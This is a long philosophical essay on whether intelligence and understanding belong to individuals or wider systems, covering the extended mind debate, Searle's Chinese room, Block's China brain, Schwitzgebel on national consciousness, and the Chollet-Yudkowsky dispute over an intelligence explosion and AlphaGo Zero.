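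They therefore add what they call the specificity condition. Something counts as part of the intelligent system only if the performance needs it and it is not present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he would also need it to play tennis or do mathematics, so oxygen is not part of the system. A notebook that contained only street directions would be part of the system, because it helps with only one type of task.

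The condition gives the wrong result for the plant. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen but not, at least for a while, to draw up water or bend towards the light. Carbon dioxide is therefore specific to one of the plant's activities and, under the condition, should count as part of the system.

The specificity condition also excludes much of what defenders of the network view care about. Language and writing help with nearly every kind of task, so it would exclude them, as it does oxygen. It may even exclude Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind largely because he relies on it all the time, for all sorts of purposes, but under this condition such broad use is a reason to leave it out.

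Otto's brain is present in all his tasks too, so the condition seems to exclude him as well. Barack and Jaegle answer that the problem arises only once we have an agent and ask what else belongs with it. "For better or worse, we presuppose the agent", they write. By an agent they mean, at a minimum, a rule for turning situations and rewards into actions, together with whatever carries out the rule. Their answer is consistent, but if we have to pick out the individual agent before we can find the boundary of the larger system, they can't show that the individual was the wrong place to start. They also claim only that their two conditions capture a range of central cases, not that either is necessary or sufficient.

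Their treatment of fragility raises the same difficulty. They treat a glass as fragile by itself, although it breaks only when something hits it. If everything a response requires is part of the system, then fragility should belong to the glass and the hammer together. They could reply that the hammer merely sets off the response, as the bulb does in the circuit. But a dropped glass also needs gravity and a hard floor to break, and these contribute to the break much as the street grid contributes to Otto's walk. We would still call the glass fragile in orbit, where it would float away unharmed.

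Some dispositions depend on surroundings. A key can open a front door only while the door has the right lock, and if a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power without itself changing. Yet the power belongs to the key, and the lock is not part of the key. Intelligence could depend on surroundings just as heavily and still belong to the person. The cases of Otto, Notto and Wotto are therefore evidence for the support claim, but they don't establish the ownership claim.

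### Part of the mind or a tool for it?

Unlike gravity, the notebook contains the information that guides Otto's steps. This is the best reason to treat the notebook as part of his thinking, and it has led to a long dispute.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa joke that Clark would say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They say defenders of the extended mind keep confusing being connected to a thinker with being part of one. Nerve cells, for example, make a muscle contract but are not part of it.

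This is a good objection to any argument that goes directly from "Otto needs the notebook" to "the notebook is part of what is intelligent". It is less fair to Clark and Chalmers, who never say that a notebook or a pencil thinks. They argue from the job the notebook does, not just from Otto's connection to it. Adams and Aizawa suggest that a rock would also count as part of your memory if you always carried and trusted it, but Otto could not learn from a rock where the museum is. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that their objections do not defeat the extended mind thesis, and Piredda (2017) also defends it in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

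Adams and Aizawa think we should look at the kind of process going on, and they propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words "53rd Street" in a notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but people couldn't settle by agreement what the firing of some group of neurons means. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information in ways that ordinary devices don't, which is why a person can recognise a face in different conditions and a DVD player can't. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their criterion is a proposal that others needn't accept.

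Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, draws attention to Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A surveying team's equipment includes a tripod, but the tripod does no surveying. Similarly, Otto and his notebook could form a single system that finds museums, even if all the thinking in it happened in Otto's head.

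Rupert offers an alternative, which he calls embedded cognition, that keeps much of what is attractive about the extended mind. He holds that thinking relies on outside things more heavily than we used to suppose but still takes place inside the organism. Imagine a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He doesn't need to compare everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her, because he can look for signs of life. The room makes the problem easier, but he still solves it with his eyes and brain. Rupert's view is very close to the support claim.

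He also uses a telephone example to challenge the original Otto case. Otto can get any listed number by calling directory assistance. The service is always available, he can reach it easily, and he trusts the operator's answers. If those three features were enough for belief, Otto would already have true beliefs about vast numbers of telephone numbers he has never heard, which is absurd. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this by insisting on their fourth feature, that Otto must have consciously accepted the information in the past. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto. If it determines what counts as his belief, the inner mind has a special authority after all, and it is natural to describe the notebook as a tool that this mind uses.

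Defenders of the extended mind often answer that their theory would make for better psychology. Rupert doubts this, because memory on paper behaves very differently from memory in the head. To take part in a long conversation, people have to keep track of what has been said. Someone who relied on a notebook for this would hold up the conversation while looking things up. Rupert concludes that psychologists would gain little by treating the two as the same kind of thing. His argument counts against the claim that memory in general extends beyond the head, but less against the claim about Otto, whose notebook replaces only the slower kind of memory that stores addresses.

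No measurement of Otto's performance could decide between these theories, since both predict that he will do worse without his notebook. When two theories explain the facts equally well, Rupert prefers the one that changes less of what we already believe, which here is the embedded account. That seems reasonable in Otto's case. The embedded account is harder to apply to a navigation team, because it depends on identifying a user and his tools, and it isn't clear which sailor is the user and which are the tools.

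### Fred the toolmaker and George the button-pusher

Barack and Jaegle draw three consequences from their view. First, intelligence is context-bound, so we can't describe how intelligent an agent is without saying where it is. For instance, researchers long underestimated animals because they tested the animals in settings quite unlike their natural ones. Second, intelligence is task-particular. A mathematics exam taken with a calculator requires different skills than the same exam taken without one, so the two are different tasks. Third, intelligence is incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure for comparing the intelligence of different agents in different contexts.

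They illustrate this with two imaginary toolmakers. Fred makes Mousterian stone tools, which date from tens of thousands of years ago. He served a long apprenticeship and invented new techniques, and his axes are the best of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and presses buttons in an automated factory, which runs a little less efficiently when he stops paying attention. His tools are far better than Fred's. George would also win on any modern intelligence test, while Fred would win on any test of skills from his own world. Even raising both from infancy in George's world might not show which of them is more intelligent, because Fred succeeded partly by tolerating years of strict authority, which might not help him there.

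The example shows that output is a poor guide to a person's intelligence. But George's factory hardly needs him, and that is a fact about George. A lap time similarly depends on both the driver and the car, so racing teams learn about drivers by putting them in the same car. We could do the same with Fred and George by giving them both stones and then, after some training, giving them both the buttons. Barack and Jaegle are right that we can't predict how Fred would do in George's world, but that doesn't make the question meaningless.

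On a rival account, doing well across many surroundings is a property of the agent. Let V(A, X) stand for how well agent A does in surroundings X. Barack and Jaegle attribute each value of V to the pair of A and X. But we can hold A fixed and let X vary, which gives a complete profile of how A would do in different surroundings. This profile describes A and stays the same wherever she goes.

Their own treatment of glass supports this. They say we find out whether a glass is fragile by investigating how it responds in many contexts, such as falling from a countertop or being under a hammer. They then attribute the fragility to the glass, not to each pairing of glass and context. They add in a footnote that without his illness, Wotto could learn to find his way through the woods by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. The woods would be the same and he would still have no phone, so the improvement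 would have to come from Wotto.

Gershenson would disagree, since he holds that whether a behaviour is intelligent depends on the context and on who is judging. That may be true of a single action, but it is less plausible for a profile of how someone would act across many situations. A person who would find her way home from almost anywhere differs from one who would get lost almost everywhere, whoever is judging.

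### General intelligence without a single scale

The rival account has a difficulty of its own, which is how to turn a profile into a verdict. Barack and Jaegle describe two agents and two tests. Agent A scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then

A's total = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

B's total = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5

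A and B score the same if the tests count equally (w = 0.5). A scores higher if w is greater than that, and B if it is less. Unless there is a reason to prefer one weight to another, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

However, some agents are still comparable. Suppose agent C scores 1 on the first test and 0.6 on the second. C beats B whatever the weights are, and beats A unless the second test counts for nothing. Barack and Jaegle accept that we can compare agents one task at a time, and rank them overall if we choose a way of combining the tasks. But they have good grounds for rejecting a single ranking of all agents that doesn't depend on such a choice.

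Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach this more moderate conclusion without the ownership claim. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They also stress how much everyone depends on the right surroundings. A person could achieve almost nothing in the deep sea or interstellar space. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server has no power in the desert would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for swimming badly. Even so, they attribute the capacity to the person or machine, not to the larger system that includes the surroundings.

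They do deny that general intelligence forms a single scale on which machines rise from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. They call this the linear model, and their criticism of it builds on earlier work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. The standard for "human level" also changes. Many people considered chess a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it, and then decided that it showed less than they had thought.

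Chilson and Schwitzgebel perhaps give too little weight to *g*, the general factor in people's test scores, which makes a single number more informative about people than their argument suggests. But a factor found among people doesn't provide a common scale for people and machines. A person with a high IQ score can nearly always follow a film or find the way to the shops, whereas a language model with the same score might be unable to do either. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and this doesn't establish that the models have human-level general intelligence.

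Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain what they call a strange intelligence, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that sorts images will mislabel it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never understood the picture, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. We can therefore infer little about a machine's overall abilities from a ridiculous mistake or from a brilliant result on one kind of test.

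### Is human-level AI impossible?

Barack and Jaegle go further and conclude that artificial general intelligence "in the strict sense is impossible". One of their reasons is that nobody can perform tasks in general. Doing well on a set of tests under given conditions is just one more particular task, however broad the set. This is a sensible warning about test results, but human-level AI, in its usual sense, only has to match a person's limited range of tasks. They allow for this, saying that artificial general intelligence is incoherent only if we don't qualify "general", and that work on machines with many abilities need not be fruitless.

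They also discuss a machine that is better than the smartest person at everything people now do. They argue that such a machine could exist only in a world with new technology and a changed culture, where people would have the machine as part of their own surroundings. Comparing the machine with people without it would therefore be unfair.

This reply makes superintelligence impossible only by changing what counts as human performance. If a person may use the machine and present its answers as her own, the machine can never answer questions better than she does, however capable it is. It might still discover medicines that no person could have found without it. Those medicines, and any dangers that came with them, would be just as new whether we credited the discovery to the machine or to humanity and the machine together.

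More practically, they conclude that developers can improve an AI system by improving its surroundings, not only its hardware and algorithms. If they are right, the support claim is true of machines as well as people. It gives engineers more to work on but doesn't limit what they can achieve.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would give up the labels "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence". Their argument undermines forecasts of when machines will pass the human level on a single scale of intelligence. But a machine could be superintelligent without such a scale if, like agent C, it did better than people at nearly every individual task. They think this unlikely as long as machines differ so much from us in design, but that prediction doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale.

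## The Chinese room: which system understands?

In his Chinese room argument, Searle claims that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. In 1980 some defenders of strong AI, in Searle's sense of the term, agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but replied that the whole room does.

### The man and the rule book

Searle aimed the argument at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't. The program could give the same answer because its writers had given it general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that such a program understood the story and explained how people understand stories.

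Searle tests this by imagining that he does the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing: general information about restaurants, a story and some questions. Nobody tells him which is which.
3. He follows a rule book, written in English, to work out which characters to pass back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes.
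4. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
5. He is now doing everything that a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story.
6. So running the program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it doesn't understand the story either.

For comparison, he also answers questions about stories in English. People outside see his English answers as no better than his Chinese ones, but in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

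Searle concludes only that running the right program could not be enough to produce thought. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines and they do. He also allows that something made of different materials might think, if it had the same power to produce thought as a brain.

### Bits of paper

The systems reply, which Searle heard from people at Berkeley, rejects step 6. On this view, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, so the man's failure to understand it doesn't show that the system fails to.

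Searle found it hard to see how anyone could believe that a man and some paper together understand what the man does not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted a letter from Searle in The New York Review of Books, in which Searle insists that all the "bits of paper" in the world add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that Searle had misunderstood, since nobody claimed that they did. The claim was about the man and the paper together, as Clark and Chalmers's claim was about Otto and his notebook together.

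In his main, more careful answer, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and the characters and does all the work in his head, so he can leave the room. The entire system is now inside him, but he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's teeth can fit in a matchbox even though he can't. Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two largely separate systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle's story gives them some support. The man will say no if you ask him in English whether he speaks Chinese, but if you ask him in Chinese, he has to answer as a native speaker would, which presumably means saying yes. He might also write in Chinese that he loves hamburgers when he actually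 hates them.

Searle replies that the two systems are nothing alike. The English one knows what hamburgers are, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers would fool a Chinese speaker, but the dispute is about whether fooling people proves understanding.

Searle is right that good answers don't settle whether the system understands Chinese. But when he describes what the system knows, he describes what the man knows, and his opponents deny that these are the same. Neither side has an independent way to check. This is a bigger problem for Searle, because he claims to have shown that no program could be enough for understanding. His story shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what the symbols mean, but this leaves open whether something else in the situation understands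 them.

Searle also objects that the systems reply would make minds far too common. If input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, he says, then stomachs understand, since they process food and we could describe what they do as a program. A defender can answer that the room replies to questions and a stomach doesn't. Still, some writers do apply mental terms very widely. In the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles counts the rule book, the basket of characters and even the slot in the door as "cognizers". She concludes that the room can be said to know Chinese, "at least in a behavioral sense". Searle could agree with that, since he grants that the room behaves as if it knew Chinese. Hayles recognises that she is redefining "know" so that it doesn't require consciousness, and she expects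 that this wouldn't satisfy Searle.

### A nation with radios

The philosopher Ned Block had already described a much larger system of this kind in an argument against functionalism. Functionalism holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causes and effects, not because of what it is made of. If that is true, anything with the right organisation has a mind.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagines a table that lists every state you could be in and every input you could receive, and gives your response and your next state. Under one row, for example, if you are in state G and light 17 comes on, you press button 191 and go into state M. Each row is given to one of the billion people then living in China. Everyone has a two-way radio linked to an artificial body, and satellites display the current state where the whole country can see it. For an hour, the nation controls this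 body exactly as your brain controls yours.

A functionalist has to say that for this hour the nation has a mind like yours and feels pain if somebody hits the body. Block finds this absurd. His doubt is mainly about feelings, while Searle's is about understanding, but both describe a system with the right organisation and ask whether we can believe it has a mind.

Each of Block's citizens handles a row of the table, though people sometimes describe them as playing the part of neurons. A billion people would be far too few to cover every row. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number at 10^30,000,000 or more. The eye alone has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If each can be on or off, there are 2^100,000,000 possible patterns, or about 10^30,000,000, and the table needs at least one row for each. Nobody can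 picture so many people, so it is hard to trust our sense of what they could or couldn't feel together. But if each person did the job of one neuron instead, Block would need about 100 billion people, roughly a dozen times the population of the Earth. His question is just as puzzling with that number, which we can more or less imagine.

The nation would also be extremely slow. Block thinks this is irrelevant, because we might one day meet creatures so slow that we could see them conversing only in time-lapse films, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no minds.

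He also considers why we should doubt that the nation has feelings but not that the brain does, since grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. One answer is that each of us knows from our own case that brains can have feelings, but we don't know this about nations. The other is that the nation's organisers designed it to imitate a person, so when the body screams, the design explains the scream and we don't need to suppose that anything feels pain.

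The point about design is a good reason to distrust an imitation, but nobody designed real nations to imitate a person.

### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, considers whether a real nation is conscious. He uses "materialism" to mean the view that we have conscious experiences because of how our matter is organised. He begins with two claims that most materialists already accept, that rabbits are conscious and that aliens who talked and behaved like us would be conscious even with very different bodies.

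He then imagines two kinds of alien. The supersquids do their thinking in a thousand detachable limbs, which exchange light signals while swimming separately. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, learn our language and enjoy Shakespeare, but instead of neurons they have ten million insects in their heads and humps. No individual insect knows who Shakespeare was. If both kinds of alien are conscious, a conscious being can be in many pieces, and its parts can be animals. And if rabbits are conscious, a conscious being needn't be especially clever.

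Schwitzgebel argues that the United States meets every remaining condition. He counts about 10¹⁴ connections between a brain's neurons. About 3 × 10⁸ people live in the United States, each eye has 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and people spend most of their time looking at things that other people made or arranged. Even if only one three-hundredth of what they see counts as communication, they have 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections among them.

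That count is generous, because someone who looks at a brick wall hardly gets a message from the bricklayer, but Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't depend on it. Mice have fewer than 10⁸ neurons, and he accepts that a huge download wouldn't be conscious however much information it contained. He puts more weight on what the country does with its information. It pursues goals, responds to attacks, counts its own population and negotiates with other countries. He concludes that, if materialism is true, the country probably has its own stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens.

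When he announced a draft of the paper in a blog post, *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept its conclusion, give up materialism, look for a way to keep materialism without the conclusion, or lose confidence in this style of metaphysics.

The obvious solution is a rule that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted such a rule for pain, to exclude swarms of bees, but gave no argument for it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a more developed version, in which only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that a large and complicated enough election might integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would then make every voter unconscious, although they would all go on talking and acting as before.

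Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists another principle for denying that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle may not rule out consciousness in all actual groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on internal details of its members, and seems ad hoc.

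David Chalmers suggested a more interesting objection, without endorsing it. The United States can do complicated things mostly because its people can, and only to a small extent because of how they are connected. If an anthead had two intelligent people in its hump instead of ten million insects, and they talked things over and decided what the mammoth should do, we would naturally say that it contained two minds, not three. The United States may be more like this anthead than like a brain.

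This seems to me a promising way to keep the antheads and exclude the United States, but it is awkward for the network view. It counts most heavily against groups of skilled people, such as a navy crew or a firm of engineers, the groups that defenders of the ownership claim usually have in mind. It doesn't count against Block's nation, where each citizen follows one trivial rule and the organisation does the rest.

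Anyone who says that networks can have mental properties of their own therefore has to say which networks do. If the right behaviour is enough, the Chinese room understands Chinese, and strong AI in Searle's sense could be true. If understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, a group of people understands only what its members understand, unless the group also has those powers. Many other criteria, such as Chalmers's, fall between these two, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. Block calls a theory of mind "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them and "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that don't, and each criterion risks one of these faults. Someone who says only that a ship's team found the ship's position doesn't have to choose a criterion.

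### Turing's clerk

Edwin Hutchins, who studied such a team, thought that AI had drawn the boundary in the wrong place from the beginning. His argument in *Cognition in the Wild* goes back to the Turing machine, the mathematical model of computation that Turing published in 1936. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the word "computer" in Turing's paper still meant a human being. Turing started from a person calculating on squared paper and broke the work down into simple steps, such as reading a symbol, writing another and moving to the next square. In the machine, a long tape replaces the paper and a control unit replaces the person.

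Hutchins reads Turing's model as a description of a person working with symbols on paper, and says that AI researchers later put this whole system inside the head. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, where he later summarizes the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, he says that cognitive science made a "category error" by attributing the properties of a person interacting with other people and things to whatever is inside the person. His reading guide to the chapter, UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, says that this is how symbols came to be seen as the basic machinery of thought.

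The man in the Chinese room is a computer in the 1936 sense, a person who calculates by following rules. He handles the symbols, but answering questions in Chinese takes the man, the rules and the paper together. We shouldn't be surprised that he doesn't know what the answers mean, because a clerk can fill in a tide table without knowing that it has anything to do with the sea. By having the man memorise the rule book, Searle moves the paper into the head, which is what Hutchins accuses AI of doing.

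Hutchins's reading counts against only one part of strong AI, the claim that programs explain how people understand. If the model originally described a clerk with his paper, we have less reason to assume that it describes what a brain does by itself. But an electronic computer contains the equivalents of both the clerk and the paper, so it should be able to do whatever they can do together. Hutchins's history doesn't show whether that includes understanding.

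Even the claim that human brains work on symbols could still be true. An idea that starts as a description of one thing can turn out to be true of another. Engineers built pumps long before anyone knew that the heart is one. We have to study brains to find out whether they work on symbols.

### Why critics of AI can't easily use both arguments

The Chinese room argument, which holds that programs don't understand, is hard to combine with the view that intelligence belongs to networks rather than single brains, though a skeptic of strong AI might want to use both. Searle thinks that understanding comes from the biology of an individual brain. If the man and his paper together can't understand more than the man does, it is hard to see how a crew with its charts, or a scientific community with its libraries, could understand more than its members do. If such groups can, then the man's failure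 to understand Chinese doesn't show that the room fails to understand it. Hayles observes that Searle and the supporters of strong AI both take the individual thinker as their model.

Searle also says that we find it natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He thinks such talk is metaphorical and proves nothing. He could say the same about a team that "knows" where its ship is.

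A critic could still hold that some networks support understanding but the room is the wrong kind. Perhaps words have meaning for us because we learned them by using them with other people, about things we could both see. The learning claim would then describe part of what understanding is, and it would explain what the man lacks. He exchanges messages with Chinese speakers all day, but that contact isn't enough, because he has never connected a character with the thing it stands for, such as a hamburger.

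But a machine might have the right kind of history. Searle discusses a reply from Yale that puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the idea that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols, which is a fair point against strong AI as he defines it. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle is again assuming that if the man inside doesn't understand, nothing does. A critic who accepts the systems reply for human groups can't assume this, and so would have to allow that a robot brought up among people might understand, even if a program in a box doesn't.

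Because Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, the evidence about problem-solving discussed so far does not help settle which system, if any, understands. For the same reason, his argument does not rule out human-level AI or superintelligence, including a machine that discovers new medicines without understanding them.

### Language models in the room

Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have made Searle's question practical. In January 2026, Rapaport wrote that some people believe these models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He uses the Chinese room to represent the view that the models could pass without being intelligent. Others think the models have passed and are showing signs of intelligence, and still others think they haven't passed.

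Rapaport thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. Someone who accepts an AI-written answer at the top of search results treats it like the word of a knowledgeable person, and may be misled whether or not the model understood the question. This is sensible advice about how to treat a model's answers, but it doesn't answer Searle, who could agree that people will be misled and still ask whether anything in the machine understood.

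Searle's story is also harder to imagine with a language model than with Schank's program. Schank's group wrote its information about restaurants by hand, and we can imagine a man looking it up in a book. In a language model, the rules are billions of numbers that the computer adjusted during training. Searle's argument covers any program, so the man would have to multiply and add these numbers himself. With 100 billion of them, he would need about 200 billion steps for each word or part of a word, which would take more than 6,000 years at one step a second.

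Block would say that speed is irrelevant, and being slow doesn't help the man understand. But step 5 seems obvious largely because we can picture the man at his desk, and step 6 because there seems to be nothing else in the room that could understand. Nobody can picture him memorising 100 billion numbers and working with them for thousands of years, so we should be less confident about what such a system would understand. Dennett made a similar complaint in his exchange with Searle, pointing out that a program able to pass every such test would be many orders of magnitude grander than anything yet written.

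Some writers use Searle's conclusion to explain the mistakes that AI systems make. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, argues that these systems go wrong because computation can't understand anything. His paper came out before today's language models, but people still say much the same about them. But the room in Searle's thought experiment makes no mistakes despite having no understanding, so a lack of understanding can't be enough to explain why a system gets things wrong. The quality of later models' answers therefore neither refutes nor supports Searle's conclusion.

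## Go programs and the dispute over an intelligence explosion

Searle's argument is about understanding, so it does not rule out a machine that outdoes people at everything. François Chollet's essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) is the best-known attempt to use the network view to argue against such a machine. Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He argues that no machine could become vastly more intelligent than people by redesigning itself, because most human intelligence lies outside the brain.

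He was disputing a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed us at all intellectual activities could design better machines than we can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the argument. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

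Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for the machine that would start the process, answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the passages he quotes, Chollet relies on four premises:

1. Intelligence is situational. A mind is suited to a particular body, environment and set of problems, so nothing is intelligent in general.
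2. Human ability is mostly stored in civilisation. Chollet writes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".
3. Exceptional brains don't give people exceptional power.
4. Every self-improving system runs into bottlenecks, so progress stays roughly linear.

The second premise includes the ownership claim, but Chollet defends it mainly with evidence for the learning claim.

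### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a program has to predict coin flips and has just seen a thousand heads in a row. If every possible sequence is equally likely, a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads, so the program can only guess. The same holds whatever it has seen, so every method of prediction is right half the time, averaged over all possible sequences.

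The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to problem-solving in general. Chollet writes that no algorithm "can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it is irrelevant, because the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. It has regularities that a mind can learn. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, for someone who starts with no idea how often a coin comes up heads. After M heads and N tails,

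probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, this gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds.

A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time but hopeless for one that does so 7 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on the first coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn the second coin too. But it uses only the counts of heads and tails, so if the two alternate it will keep giving each a probability of about 1/2, while a person soon sees the pattern. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an ideal method, which no real computer could carry out, that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs.

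Each of these predictors handles a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and none of them need do much worse than guessing in a world without order. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem places no useful limit on machines. It averages over worlds that are nearly all patternless, where people don't do well either. Even if there is no single scale of intelligence, a machine could be better than people at finding almost every kind of pattern in our world.

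Chollet also asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that people with a set of controls could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He adds that human intelligence is general enough to work on the Moon. But astronauts got there in rockets that no single person could have built, and they would have died quickly without their suits. The landing shows the range of places human civilisation can reach, which is close to Chollet's own point.

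### Children without a culture

Chollet turns to feral children for evidence of what happens to an untaught brain, which IQ scores could not show. These children spend their earliest years outside human society, and he says they "don't develop any human intelligence" and can't acquire language when they return. He admits that the evidence is scarce.

If this is true, it supports the learning claim. But such children have usually gone without teaching and also without care, company and perhaps enough food. Some may also have had a disability before they were abandoned. It is hard to tell from their histories what effect each of these had.

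Yudkowsky does not dispute the facts, but he compares them with sight. The visual cortex develops badly in a child who sees nothing, but that doesn't mean everything needed for vision comes from outside. Our ancestors always had light, so evolution could produce a brain that relied on it. He thinks that if one ancestral child in ten had grown up in total darkness, our brains would probably have evolved to wire themselves without light. Children have likewise always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could develop alone.

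Under his argument, the claim about learning can still hold for humans, but it doesn't follow that it holds for machines, because something evolution never had to build may still be possible to build. He points out that natural selection produced no animals with steel bones, but engineers put steel in skyscrapers. Whether a machine can in fact do without a culture is a separate question, which has a clear answer for one narrow skill.

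### Three days of self-play

People have built up the art of Go, a two-player board game, over many generations. Future masters start as children and learn from stronger players and from records of old games. Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person who had to reinvent the art alone could beat a lowest-ranked professional.

The first version of AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, also started from other people's games. It trained on a large collection of them before it improved by playing against itself. Less than two years later, DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and received the rules but no human games. It learned as follows:

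1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses these suggestions to search ahead, which usually finds better moves than the network alone.
3. It plays both sides of a game in this way until one side wins.
4. It adjusts the network so that next time its suggestions are closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

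The better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind reported that after three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the idea that great skill always has to come from a culture, because it had no teachers and its only opponent was itself. Human civilisation still made it possible, since people invented the game, the learning method and the chips. But those people, like the surveyor's teachers, are not part of the system that now plays Go.

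AlphaGo Zero, however, improved its play but not the learning method that people had given it, so it is not an example of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky himself calls such programs a case of fast progress without a seed AI. He claims that a more general machine, an "AGI Zero", might get past human science in the same way. After all, he writes, "Human civilization taught itself by a certain sort of self-play".

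The comparison is weakest on the features that make Go easy for a program. A Go program can calculate exactly which position will follow any move, so it can practise entirely in simulation, but nobody can calculate exactly what a new drug will do in a human body. The winner of a finished game can also be determined with certainty and almost no effort, whereas a clinical trial may take years and still mislead. Finally, self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength, while scientific problems don't arrive in order of difficulty.

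A scientific machine would therefore have to wait for experiments, as people do. Yudkowsky replies that a machine could need some experience without needing a lot. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that a machine must learn slowly because it must learn from the world. But he has no better evidence than they do about how little experience would be enough, and Go can't provide it, because a program can play huge numbers of games quickly. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can check many proofs and test many programs by itself.

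In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero could be considered an inefficient learner despite being superhuman at Go, because it played 4.9 million games in training. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many, and professionals become very good at Go with far fewer.

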